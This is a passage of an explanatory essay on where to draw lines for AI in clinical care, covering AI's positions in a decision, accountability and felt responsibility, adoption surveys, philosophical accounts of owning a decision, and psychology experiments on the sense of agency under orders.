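# Where to draw the line for AI in health care, and what makes a clinical decision feel one's own

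## What does it mean to draw a line for AI in health care?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care is software that does work that has required the training and judgement of clinicians (doctors, nurses and others licensed to treat patients), such as reading a scan, estimating a patient's risk of an illness, writing up a visit or suggesting a treatment. Hospitals have used programs of this kind for many years. Generative AI, which produces text in ordinary language, is newer. It now answers doctors' questions, drafts their letters to patients and prepares orders for drugs and tests. Clinicians are still accountable for most of this work to their patients, licensing boards and the courts. Drawing a line for AI means deciding how much of a task the software may do and which person or organisation is accountable for the result.

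The lines that matter for AI in health care fall within individual tasks, and finding them means breaking a clinical decision into its parts. Most US doctors already use AI in some form, so a line between medicine with AI and medicine without it would be of little use.

### The steps of a clinical decision

A family doctor gets a request to renew a patient's lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. AI has already prepared the renewal, with the usual dose and quantity and a note that the patient's recent readings are on target, and it needs only her approval. A week earlier, in a message about something else, the patient mentioned a new dry cough. This is one of the best-known side effects of ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril. The side effect is seldom dangerous, but it can last as long as the patient takes the drug, so doctors often switch to a drug of another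 class. This patient's cough could also be from a cold. The case is ordinary, and the US state of Utah already has a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions.

To handle the request properly, someone has to gather the information (the readings, the other drugs, the message about the cough) and interpret it to judge whether the lisinopril is causing the cough. Someone then recommends a course, such as renewing, switching or waiting a week, and someone chooses. Acting means sending the prescription to the pharmacy, and following up means asking some weeks later whether the cough has gone and the blood pressure has held. An experienced doctor may get from the first step to the fifth in under a minute and never think of them as separate. The distinction starts to matter with AI because software can take over one step without taking over the others.

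Doctors already use AI at most stages of care. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of the doctors who answered used AI to summarise patients' charts, which is a way of gathering information, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. (The association is the largest body of US doctors and has its own policies on AI, which it prefers to call augmented intelligence.) AI summarised medical research and standards of care, the material from which recommendations come, for 39% of them, up from 13% in 2024, and drafted replies to patients' messages for 19%. There are also AI tools for follow-up. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), an overview from a US health-policy research organisation, includes devices that monitor patients between visits.

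AI is harder to see at the step of choosing. Some health insurers openly use it to decide requests for prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement in advance to pay for a treatment. In the doctor's office, its effect is less direct. Software that presents one finished renewal and an "approve" button leaves the choice to the doctor but also shapes what she sees and what takes effort. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, calls this "soft delegation". This is an opinion paper, and it would take experiments to measure how strongly such prompts sway clinicians.

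An error at an early step can also carry through all the later ones. Suppose the software used the medication list and the blood pressure readings but not the patient's messages, which mentioned the cough. The doctor would find that the recommendation agrees with the summary beside it, because both leave out the cough. She could catch the mistake only by going back to the record herself, which is the work the software was supposed to save her.

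### Five positions that AI can hold

Drawing a line means deciding both which step AI enters and what stands between its output and the patient. Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities for the latter.

| Position of AI | What happens to the lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|
| It drafts | AI writes part of the order or a reply to the patient. The doctor completes it, corrects it and sends it. |
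| It advises | AI recommends renewal, or warns that the drug may explain the cough. The doctor decides and writes the order. |
| It acts after prior review | AI prepares the whole renewal and transmits it to the pharmacy once the doctor has approved it. |
| It acts with later review | AI transmits the renewal. A clinician checks it afterwards, or checks a sample of such renewals. |
| It acts alone | AI transmits the renewal, and no clinician looks at it unless the patient or the pharmacist raises a problem. |

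Software that informs or recommends while a clinician decides is called decision support. Autonomous clinical AI is AI whose output takes effect for a patient without a clinician approving that case first, whether or not one reviews it later. This definition doesn't depend on how capable the software is. A crude program that renewed every prescription on its due date would be autonomous, while even the most advanced language model would not be if it only drafted letters for a doctor to finish.

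A clinic can move the same program from one position to another by changing a setting, but the position can also drift while the setting stays the same. For a working session in May 2026, the Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* gave participants the case of a primary care doctor with 2,400 patients. AI sorts her inbox, drafts replies and identifies patients the practice should contact. She approves the actions it recommends, though she has not personally assessed most of the patients involved. Formally, this is prior review. The organisers asked whether it was delegation or abdication, and the answer depends on what she does before she approves the actions.

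How much harm AI can do depends on the task as well as on which of the five positions it occupies. AI that books appointments on its own can do limited harm, while a wrong diagnosis in a draft letter can do a lot if a tired doctor lets it through. A sensible line therefore has to specify both the task and the position. The US public seems to think similarly. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 adults about eight tasks. It found that 29% would accept AI scheduling an appointment on its own, but 3% would accept it making a diagnosis on its own. For prescription refills, 17% would accept AI alone, 53% would accept it only if a human did a final review, and 21% did not want AI to order refills at all.

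These preferences do not show which arrangement is safe. They are also based on the names of tasks, which can be misleading. Respondents were far more willing to let AI order refills alone than to let it diagnose, which makes sense if a refill is clerical work. But the lisinopril renewal involves a diagnostic question once the patient has a cough, and a rule that sorted tasks by name would still have allowed it as a refill. The Digital Medicine Society's organisers suspect that sorting by task is the wrong approach altogether. They propose asking what should stay true of the physician's role as technology changes, rather than which tasks physicians will keep. That avoids lists that go out of date, but a clinic installing a renewal program still has to decide whether the program may renew lisinopril.

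### Being responsible and feeling responsible

"Responsibility" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and people discussing AI often switch between these meanings. Accountability means that a person or organization must explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Answerability is the part of accountability that involves being able to give one's reasons for the decision. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that they must answer for a decision and its outcome.

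Suppose the doctor approves the renewal, and the patient coughs for two more months, sleeps badly and has an unnecessary chest X-ray before a colleague thinks of the lisinopril. If he complains, the doctor is accountable however she made the decision, because she approved the renewal and her employer or the licensing board can require her to explain it. Her answerability depends on whether she had a reason of her own. If she read his message and put the cough down to a cold, she has a reason, and others can judge whether it was a good one. If she approved the renewal unread, she can report that the software proposed it, but that explains how the prescription came about, not why she issued it.

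Liability is a separate matter that depends on harm, and the person who made the decision may not be the one who pays. Depending on the law and the facts, the patient may have a claim against the doctor's employer or the software's maker, and insurance often covers the cost. If the patient had stopped the tablets himself after a day and the cough had gone away, there would be little to compensate, but the doctor would still owe him an explanation.

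An employer or a manufacturer can be accountable and liable, but only people can feel responsible. A person can also be accountable for something without feeling responsible for it, or the reverse.

| | Feels responsible | Does not feel responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountable** | A doctor reads about the cough, switches the patient to another drug and rings him two weeks later because she wants to know whether she was right. | A doctor approves forty AI-prepared renewals between two appointments, the lisinopril among them. When the patient complains, she regards it as the software's mistake. |
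| **Not accountable** | A pharmacy dispenses the wrong strength of a drug that the doctor prescribed correctly. The patient faints and breaks a hip, and the doctor keeps thinking that she should have checked on him. | A doctor who joined the practice a year after the fall reads about it in the patient's record. |

Whether a doctor feels responsible for a decision does not determine whether she is accountable for it. A licensing board would not excuse the doctor with the forty renewals on the grounds that the decision never felt like hers, or discipline the doctor whose pharmacy made the error because she feels guilty. The feeling may still matter a great deal to patients, since a doctor who regards a decision as her own has more reason to open the record than one who regards it as the software's. Beger worries that automation will blur responsibility without anybody giving it up, because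 the work no longer requires anyone to take it on. Legislators can assign accountability by statute, but they have no equally direct way to make doctors feel that a decision is theirs.

### How widely clinicians and patients use AI

The American Medical Association puts the share of US physicians using AI in early 2026 at 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. A firmer figure is the 72% who had worked at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Use worldwide appears to be lower. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries around the turn of the year. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% of them use AI for work. Only 37% of respondents, and 19% of those in the US, called the tools trustworthy.

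Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied the query records of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. These records are more direct evidence than surveys, which rely on what people say they do. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* gives the number of active monthly users as 355 in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the queries. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors but did not fund the work. Growth has continued since, and Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) puts the September total at more than 42 million queries.

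The records show what clinicians asked, but not what they did with the answers. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, and about 70% of surgeons' queries had nothing to do with surgery. This matters for answerability because doctors most welcome help outside their specialty but are also least able there to tell a sound answer from a plausible one.

Patients use AI without waiting for their doctors. In a poll of 2,480 US adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Most want a quick answer, but some lack an alternative. Among people who used AI for health information, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular one. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports similar results from a Gallup survey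 in late 2025, in which 14% of recent users said they had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit.

### Why the question is pressing

Where clinicians are scarce or expensive, every rule that requires one to approve a step makes care harder to get. If a family doctor must read the record behind each prescription renewal, she sees fewer patients, and others wait longer or go without. That is the best argument for letting AI do more, and it is strongest for the people the present system serves worst. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) shows that, among people who use AI for health, those with lower incomes are more likely than others to cite cost and access as major reasons. Yet in Pew Research Center's survey, only 59% of lower-income adults would accept AI in ordering refills, with or without human review, compared with 86% of upper-income adults.

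Nobody can yet say with confidence who is accountable when AI contributes to a bad decision. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey listed clear rules on liability for errors among their top regulatory priorities, along with monitoring of AI tools once they are in use. Doximity, a professional network, polled 3,151 of its physician members between November 2025 and January 2026. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, 58% of the family doctors used AI, and 48% of all the physicians polled were concerned about legal and regulatory uncertainty.

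Policymakers often turn to human review as the remedy, and the public wants it. KFF's overview of health policy raises two questions that a requirement for review leaves open: who the reviewers are, and what means of overriding the software they have. In the lisinopril case, the reviewer is a doctor with a full inbox, and she can refuse the renewal only if something on her screen gives her a reason to.

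## What makes a decision one's own?

The doctor who approves the lisinopril renewal is accountable for it whether or not she has opened the patient's record. It is less clear that the decision is hers, because software picked the drug and the dose, and nothing she knew about the patient affected the result. Philosophers have long asked what makes an action a person's own, and they have mostly tested their answers on cases such as addiction and manipulation. The answers apply to clinicians too, because much of their work is acting on what someone else has decided or recommended. Ownership in this sense differs from psychological ownership, the feeling that a decision is "mine", which people can lack even when the decision is theirs.

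Four cases show the range of ways a clinician can come to a decision. A nurse gives a patient the mealtime insulin that the hospital's protocol sets for his blood sugar. A junior doctor discharges a patient because the consultant told her to, though she would have kept him overnight. A family doctor thinks a mole is harmless, but a dermatologist examines it, tells her that the border has changed and advises removal, and she agrees. Another family doctor thinks a similar mole is harmless until software that analyses photographs rates it as probably malignant. The software gives no explanation, and she refers the patient for removal.

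### Three accounts of ownership

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people own what they do when they act on a motive they endorse. People can have desires about their desires. Someone can crave a drug, for example, and want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for the wish that a particular desire should move one to act. A course page from Pomona College quotes his description of the unwilling addict, who can say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasted him with the wanton, who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. A doctor who approves forty prescription renewals because she wants to go home, and has never considered whether that wish should govern her prescribing, comes close to being a wanton for those few minutes. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a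 desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should settle what is the person's own.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the process that leads to an action its mechanism, and they set two conditions on it. First, the mechanism must respond to reasons. A person deciding in this way would recognise an intelligible range of reasons to act otherwise, including moral ones, and would act on at least some of them. Second, she must have made the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, she must see her choices as having effects in the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and have evidence for both beliefs. She doesn't have to do this each time she acts. A doctor who routinely relies on a tool, and accepts that colleagues will judge her by the results, has taken responsibility for her later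 uses of it as well. Some ethicists want AI to meet a standard called meaningful human control, which builds on this account.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), connected responsibility with a person's judgements about reasons. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, developed the idea into a test: a person is responsible for something if it makes sense, in principle, to demand that she justify it. It makes sense to ask people to justify their actions and beliefs, but not their height. It also makes sense to ask about many things they overlooked, since what people notice often reflects what they think matters. Smith doesn't require that the person consciously considered her reasons or still remembers them, so by this test an experienced doctor who decides in seconds is clearly responsible for her decision. The doctor who never saw the message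 about the cough is also responsible for missing it, because others can ask why she thought the record not worth opening.

Smith was replying to Shoemaker's article with the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), which divides responsibility into three kinds. According to *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her judgement, and accountability concerns the regard she showed for others. Shoemaker uses "accountability" more narrowly than most people do. His examples include a mother who can't stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker holds that the caring is hers even though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith thinks the caring does rest on reasons, such as their shared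 history, though the mother may never have put them into words.

This dispute can arise in medicine when a doctor senses that a child is seriously ill before she can point to any sign of it. On Shoemaker's view, the hunch can be hers even though she cannot yet answer for it. On Smith's view, she is already answerable for it, because it probably reflects things she has learned to see.

| | Acts on a motive she endorses (Frankfurt) | Decides by her own reasons-responsive mechanism (Fischer and Ravizza) | Can answer for her reasons (Scanlon and Smith) |
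|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows the insulin protocol | Yes, if she wants to be someone who keeps to protocols | Yes, if an untouched meal would lead her to hold back the dose | Yes for giving the dose to this patient. The committee that wrote the protocol answers for its size. |
| Junior doctor discharges under orders | No, if she obeys out of a fear that she wishes did not move her | Yes, if she would refuse a plainly dangerous order | Yes. Others can ask why she obeyed. |
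| Doctor adopts the dermatologist's opinion | Yes, if she wants to follow the better judge | Yes, if she would think again on learning that he had examined the wrong mole | Yes. She can repeat his reasons and say why she accepts them. |
| Doctor adopts the software's rating | Yes, if she wants to follow the better judge | Yes, if something could still lead her to reject the rating | Yes for relying on the software. Doubtful for the diagnosis. |

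The accounts disagree most sharply about the junior doctor. If she discharges the patient only because she fears the consultant, and wishes that fear did not move her, then on Frankfurt's account the discharge is not her own, just as taking the drug is not the unwilling addict's own. That is hard to accept in a profession. She could have refused or telephoned another consultant, and if the patient collapsed at home, a licensing board would want to know why she did neither. Her reluctance may reduce the blame, but the discharge is still her act.

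The two family doctors are harder to tell apart. Both endorse their motive, and both may be open to reasons for changing their minds. They differ only in answerability, because the dermatologist pointed to the border of the mole, while the software's output didn't identify any feature. This difference remains even if both moles turn out to be malignant and both patients are grateful. Most philosophical work on responsibility concentrates on blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* acknowledges that it does too, but a doctor can also fail to own a decision that went well.

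### The argument from opacity

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it got from its input to its output. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, an Oxford thesis, traces this to the number of variables that a deep-learning model combines, which is far more than a person can keep track of. The same feature helps to make such models accurate, so developers can't simply remove it. Opacity gives rise to an argument against deferring to these systems:

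1. A clinician owns a decision only if she can give reasons for it.
2. "The system said so" is not a reason of the required kind.
3. A clinician who defers to opaque AI has no other reason to give.
4. So a clinician who defers to opaque AI does not own the decision.

People who use the argument often leave out the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and the premise is often false. If software marks a spot on an X-ray, and the radiologist looks there and sees a fracture, then the fracture is her reason, regardless of how the software found it. The argument applies only where she cannot check the output, as with a risk score built from hundreds of measurements or a mole that the software flags but that still looks harmless to her.

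The first premise causes a different problem because, taken strictly, it would excuse careless doctors. The doctor who approved forty renewals unread has no clinical reasons for any of them, but it would be perverse to conclude that none of them was her decision. Smith's test avoids this result because it requires that others be entitled to demand reasons from the person, not that she have good ones. The premise is better read as a professional standard that clinicians ought to have reasons for their decisions. A clinician who has none falls short of that standard, but the decision is still hers.

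Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, defend something close to the second premise. They point out that an expert explains a diagnosis by citing evidence and the theories that connect it with the disease, not by describing what went on in her brain. Colleagues can challenge both the evidence and the theories. A machine-learning system finds correlations in its training data and cannot take part in such an exchange. Some methods list the features that most influenced a given output, and Kempt and Nagel accept that these lists come fairly close to reasons. But the doctor still has to interpret a list using her own assumptions, so they would treat it as extra evidence for her reasoning. Mishra argues for the opposite policy, that medicine can acceptably use opaque models without explanations.

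### Laboratory tests, specialists and drugs

Doctors already rely on many things they cannot explain. Few could describe how a laboratory measures potassium. They act on specialists' reports whose reasoning they could not reproduce, and they prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it works. If none of this makes their decisions any less their own, it is hard to see why relying on AI should.

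The comparison with the laboratory is the weakest part of this objection. A potassium level is a single measurement, and the doctor reasons from it to a diagnosis, whereas the software that rates the mole supplies the conclusion. A specialist supplies a conclusion too, but the family doctor can call him and ask why. Drugs are the best comparison. A doctor who prescribes lithium has a good reason even if she doesn't know how it works, because patients who took it in trials relapsed less often.

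A defender of the argument can reply that doctors can rely on tests and drugs because these have a track record. This is a fair objection to AI that nobody has tested properly, but it also implies that a track record can be a reason. If studies of patients like hers show that the software detects melanoma more reliably than family doctors do, the doctor can cite them just as she cites the lithium trials. Durán and Jongsma (2021) likewise argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that evidence of reliability can justify a user in believing the output of an opaque system.

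Kempt and Nagel object that a track record is a general argument and does not bear on a particular disagreement. Suppose that the software classifies 95 moles in 100 correctly and the doctor 85, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 18 or 19 moles in every 100, and the software will be right in about 77% of those disagreements. The track record therefore gives the doctor a good reason to lean towards the software, which is more than Kempt and Nagel allow. But she cannot know from it whether this mole is one of the 23% of disagreements in which she is right, and it is weaker evidence if her patient differs from those in the studies, for instance in having darker skin.

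So the doctor can explain why she relied on the software but not why this mole is malignant. That may be enough to justify removing a mole, since the operation is minor and a laboratory will examine the tissue afterwards, but it would be a weak justification for starting chemotherapy.

The other reply is that a human being is accountable for the laboratory test, the specialist's report and the drug, even if the prescribing doctor can't explain them. A laboratory director vouches for the test, and the manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator about the drug. This too distinguishes them from only some AI, because a hospital can appoint someone to test its software, monitor the errors and explain why it is fit for use. The nurse's case shows that such divided ownership can work. But the person appointed can't explain the software's output for a particular patient, whereas the dermatologist can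 explain his report because he examined the mole.

Kempt and Nagel support this point with a thought experiment. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. The example does not fully support their conclusion. If his note recommended removing a mole within the week, she would be foolish to ignore it. His being alive to take the blame would not have given her any more information about the mole. She has lost the chance to ask him why he disagreed, but another dermatologist could make up for that.

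The argument from opacity therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its stated one. A clinician who defers to well-tested but opaque AI owns the decision to rely on it, but she doesn't own the diagnosis as fully as a colleague who can defend it using the evidence. How much that matters depends on what she then does to the patient.

### Duties that no machine can hold

Edmund Pellegrino, a US physician and philosopher who wrote much of his work with David Thomasma, gave a different reason for keeping clinical decisions with people. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) applies his ideas to AI. Pellegrino thought medicine has an internal morality, meaning duties that follow from what medicine is for. Illness makes people dependent and threatens their freedom and their sense of who they are. A clinician who offers to help makes what he called an act of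 profession, a public promise to use her knowledge for their good.

She keeps the promise by answering three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Tests have long helped with the diagnosis, and AI can now set out the possible treatments. Deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom, because the answer depends on the patient's values and circumstances as well as the facts. If the man on lisinopril sings in a choir, a dry cough that another patient would put up with may be reason enough to change the drug.

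Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that AI cannot hold the duties involved. On Pellegrino's view, a moral agent has to understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and they find that AI does none of these. It cannot answer for how general knowledge applies to one person, respond to someone's suffering or exercise practical wisdom. But they consider it a professional failing to refuse, without justification, to use a tool proven to reduce errors.

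Some critics reject the idea that medicine can generate its own morality. Robert Veatch, an American bioethicist, argued in 2001 that people decide what medicine is for based on beliefs they hold as members of a religion or a society. If he is right, a society could decide that some clinical tasks do not need a professional's personal commitment. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody accepted in the same year that medicine has an internal morality but argued that it evolves. Gordon and Gunkel, whom Omeljančiuk and colleagues discuss, do not treat a lack of inner properties such as free will as grounds for excluding AI from moral agency. They look at its relations with people instead. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that the relation that matters in medicine is a face-to-face meeting, which AI cannot take part in. That reply is persuasive for breaking bad news but much less so for reading a scan,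 because most patients never meet the radiologist.

A more practical difficulty is that a person can keep a promise without carrying out every step herself. A doctor who has promised to look after a patient's blood pressure might keep that promise by having software renew his tablets, provided she has good evidence that this is safe and he can reach her if the tablets make him cough. Pellegrino's view gives a strong reason for having someone who has made the promise, but a much weaker one for having that person approve each renewal.

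Omeljančiuk and colleagues also conclude too quickly that, because accuracy differs from rightness, AI cannot be a better source of knowledge than clinical reasoning. Software could be better than any doctor at telling whether a mole is malignant and still be of no use in deciding whether a frail 95-year-old should have it removed.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

Reasons matter most when the clinician and the software reach different conclusions. Kempt and Nagel start from disagreements between doctors, whom they treat as epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge the evidence. On the view they adopt, a doctor who learns that a peer disagrees should become less confident and may not dismiss the other opinion without justification. The two can usually settle the matter, or find out what further evidence they need, by exchanging reasons. She cannot do this with opaque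 AI. She can neither verify its output nor show what is wrong with it, yet she has to justify whatever she decides.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes her own diagnosis first. If the AI's diagnosis matches hers, she can go ahead. If it differs, she must get a second opinion from another physician. The rule saves a colleague's time when the diagnoses match and ensures that two people consider the difficult cases. Kempt and Nagel accept that it gives up some of the speed of AI and does nothing for places without doctors. They think the need for care in those places would outweigh the concern about responsibility if developers could build diagnostic tools that laypeople can use.

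It matters whether a doctor makes her diagnosis before or after she sees the software's answer. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel foresee that a doctor might look at the answer first and construct a diagnosis to match. They suggest relying on professional ethics or designing software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. The second safeguard is more dependable, because a tired doctor can forget her professional ethics more easily than she can bypass the software.

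In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so a doctor also needs a justification when the AI agrees with her. In the earlier example, the doctor and the software would both be wrong about fewer than 1 mole in 100, but only because the example assumes that their errors are independent. In practice, a mole that misleads one may well mislead the other. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that wrong but matching judgements, which they call false confirmation, affect between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Even at 5%, the rule of disagreement would miss many errors.

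Other philosophers have considered whether the doctor should defer to the software. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, quote Grote and Berens, who wrote in 2020 that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice" because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues present this as a general defence of deference, but Grote and Berens added that it holds especially for a novice, and they did not claim to have settled the question. The qualification makes sense because a newly qualified doctor has less reason to trust her own judgement over the software's, though she will not gain experience by always giving way. Deferring may also be safer for any doctor who fears a complaint, because if things go wrong she can say she followed the software, but that has no bearing on whether deferring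 is right.

Pozzi and colleagues test the options on an invented case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather withhold them and monitor the patient closely. Deferring to the software would ignore what she has learned at the bedside, including the patient's fear of the drugs after bad experiences with them. Automatically overruling it would discard whatever information it has drawn from similar patients. A second opinion takes time that the patient may not have, and the other doctor might propose yet another treatment.

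They conclude that no standard protocol fits every disagreement and advise looking for the source of each one. The clinician's and the software's recommendations may be based on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence or different aims. Both recommendations in Dr Parker's case are cautious, but hers is meant to prevent a bleed and the software's is meant to prevent the clot from worsening. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might settle on a short course of blood thinners. That could be the right choice, but not simply because it is a compromise. It might expose the patient to bleeding without giving enough protection against the clot, and Dr Parker would need a reason for it just as she would for either of the other options.

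Looking for the source of a disagreement is good advice, and it works with the rule of disagreement better than Pozzi and colleagues suggest. When the software lacked information, as with the message about the cough, the doctor can explain the disagreement herself and doesn't need a second opinion. When both used the same evidence and she cannot find the cause, she should ask a colleague if there is time. If there isn't, she has to act on the best reasons she has and record them, including why she followed or rejected the software. A disagreement about whether to risk a bleed or a clot is partly about what the patient is willing to accept, which a colleague cannot settle. Dr Parker should tell the patient the risks of each choice and ask which they fear more.

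## What makes a decision feel one's own?

A decision can be a clinician's own by every test philosophers have proposed and still not feel like hers. For example, a junior doctor who discharges a patient on a consultant's orders may think of the discharge as something the consultant did. Psychologists study two relevant feelings. The first is the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an action and its effects. Researchers usually measure it in the laboratory, over intervals of a second or two. They usually measure the second, psychological ownership, with questionnaires at work. Feeling responsible is different from both but probably depends on them.

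### How people know that an action is theirs

Someone reaches for a light switch, and the light comes on just before his finger gets there. For a moment he can't tell whether he turned it on. People seldom have this doubt, and psychologists disagree about why it is rare.

One theory is that the feeling of ownership comes from how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to move a finger to press a light switch, it also predicts what the movement will feel like and what will follow. If the senses register what the brain predicted, the person experiences the result as her own doing. If the light comes on too early, or in the wrong room, it feels like something that merely happened. In *Conscious intention and motor cognition*, Haggard (2005) argues that both the experience of intending to act and the sense of agency come from this predictive process and are not merely inferences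 after the event.

Daniel Wegner, an American psychologist, gave inference a much larger role. In his theory, people conclude that they caused an event if they thought of it shortly beforehand, the thought fits what happened, and nothing else seems a more likely cause. This conclusion can be wrong, and Wegner studied people who felt some control over movements that someone else was making.

Both theories may be partly right, because the sense of agency has more than one level. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* distinguishes a basic feeling of agency, which people may barely notice, from a considered judgement of agency. It gives the example of a soldier in a firing squad who may be unsure whether his rifle held the customary blank or whether his bullet hit the prisoner, but who knows whether he pulled the trigger.

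The doctor who approves the lisinopril renewal is in a similar position. She knows she pressed the button, but the renewal was on her screen before she had thought of it, and the software is an obvious alternative cause. She therefore has little reason, by Wegner's conditions, to judge that the decision came from her.

### How intentional binding works

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, but people who have done harm have a motive to play down their part. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that people are less likely to distort. The most popular is intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

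Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, had nine volunteers watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. The procedure had four steps:

1. The volunteer pressed a key whenever he liked and reported where the hand had been when he pressed it. In separate trials he heard a tone and reported the time of that. The average errors served as a baseline.
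2. The key now produced the tone, always 250 milliseconds (a quarter of a second) after the press. The volunteer reported the time of the press in some blocks of trials and the time of the tone in others.
3. The researchers subtracted the baseline errors. Volunteers placed the press 15 milliseconds later than before and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap between them seemed 61 milliseconds shorter.
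4. For comparison, a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement made the volunteer's hand twitch, and the tone followed the twitch. Now the gap seemed 58 milliseconds longer. A pulse to another part of the brain, which clicked but moved nothing, made almost no difference.

The effect depends on timing. In a second experiment with 12 students, the tone seemed to come 97 milliseconds early when it always followed the press by 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds early when the delay was always 650 milliseconds. When the delay varied unpredictably, the shift was smaller at 250 milliseconds and disappeared at the longer delays. This limits what binding can reveal about medicine. It might reflect how a doctor experiences pressing "approve" and seeing the order go through, but whether the patient's cough clears up is known only weeks later.

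### Whether binding measures agency

Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain ties intentional actions to their effects, making the delay between them seem shorter. Critics reply that the brain may tie any cause to its effect, whether or not somebody intended it. In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) reanalysed their own experiment, which separated intention from causation. People in virtual reality pressed a key to light a bulb, or the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key, or they only watched the bulb light up after a delay. They then estimated the delay. If the effect depended on intention, the delay should have seemed shorter when people pressed the key themselves than when the experimenter moved their finger. Kong and colleagues found no such difference. For a bulb that appeared nearby, the data fitted no difference about nine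 times better than the difference they had expected. Both kinds of press made the delay seem shorter than when people only watched.

In the 2002 experiment, the gap between a movement and the tone after it seemed to stretch when the movement was an involuntary twitch. This looks like better evidence for intention, but *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* offers an explanation that doesn't involve intention. People noticed a twitch about 83 milliseconds late even when no tone followed, which by itself would make the gap seem short. The paper proposes that people expect a cause to take a certain time to work and adjust what they perceive towards that expectation, so a gap that seems too short grows and one that seems too long shrinks.

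For now, the critics have the stronger argument. A change in binding doesn't by itself show that somebody feels less in charge. It is stronger evidence when people's own reports change in the same direction, and the experiments on orders and automation collected both binding measurements and reports.

### Acting under orders

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested pairs of people who took turns as "agent" and "victim". On each trial the agent could press one key to earn a little money by harming the victim, or another key to do no harm. For some pairs the harm was a financial loss, and for others a painful electric shock. The agent chose freely in one condition, while the experimenter looked away. In the other, the experimenter stood beside her and ordered her to press a particular key. Each key press produced a tone,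 and the agent estimated the delay between the two.

Agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they had chosen and 437 when they had obeyed. Their estimates under orders were no different from those in a control condition with passive movements. Orders had this effect whether or not they were orders to do harm. A second experiment, which used only shocks, found a similar difference. Participants also reported how responsible they had felt, averaging 87% when they chose and 35% when they obeyed. People who obeyed therefore still felt some responsibility, and more than the 18% they reported for passive movements.

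Later experiments confirm the fall in felt responsibility but leave the effect on binding uncertain. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) repeated the financial version online with 42 people. It corrected several weaknesses: participants were never victims themselves, recorded orders replaced the experimenter, and half the group started with the orders, whereas free choice had always come first in 2016. Participants still estimated a shorter interval for free choices (348 milliseconds) than for forced ones (370), but the difference was about a third of the original.

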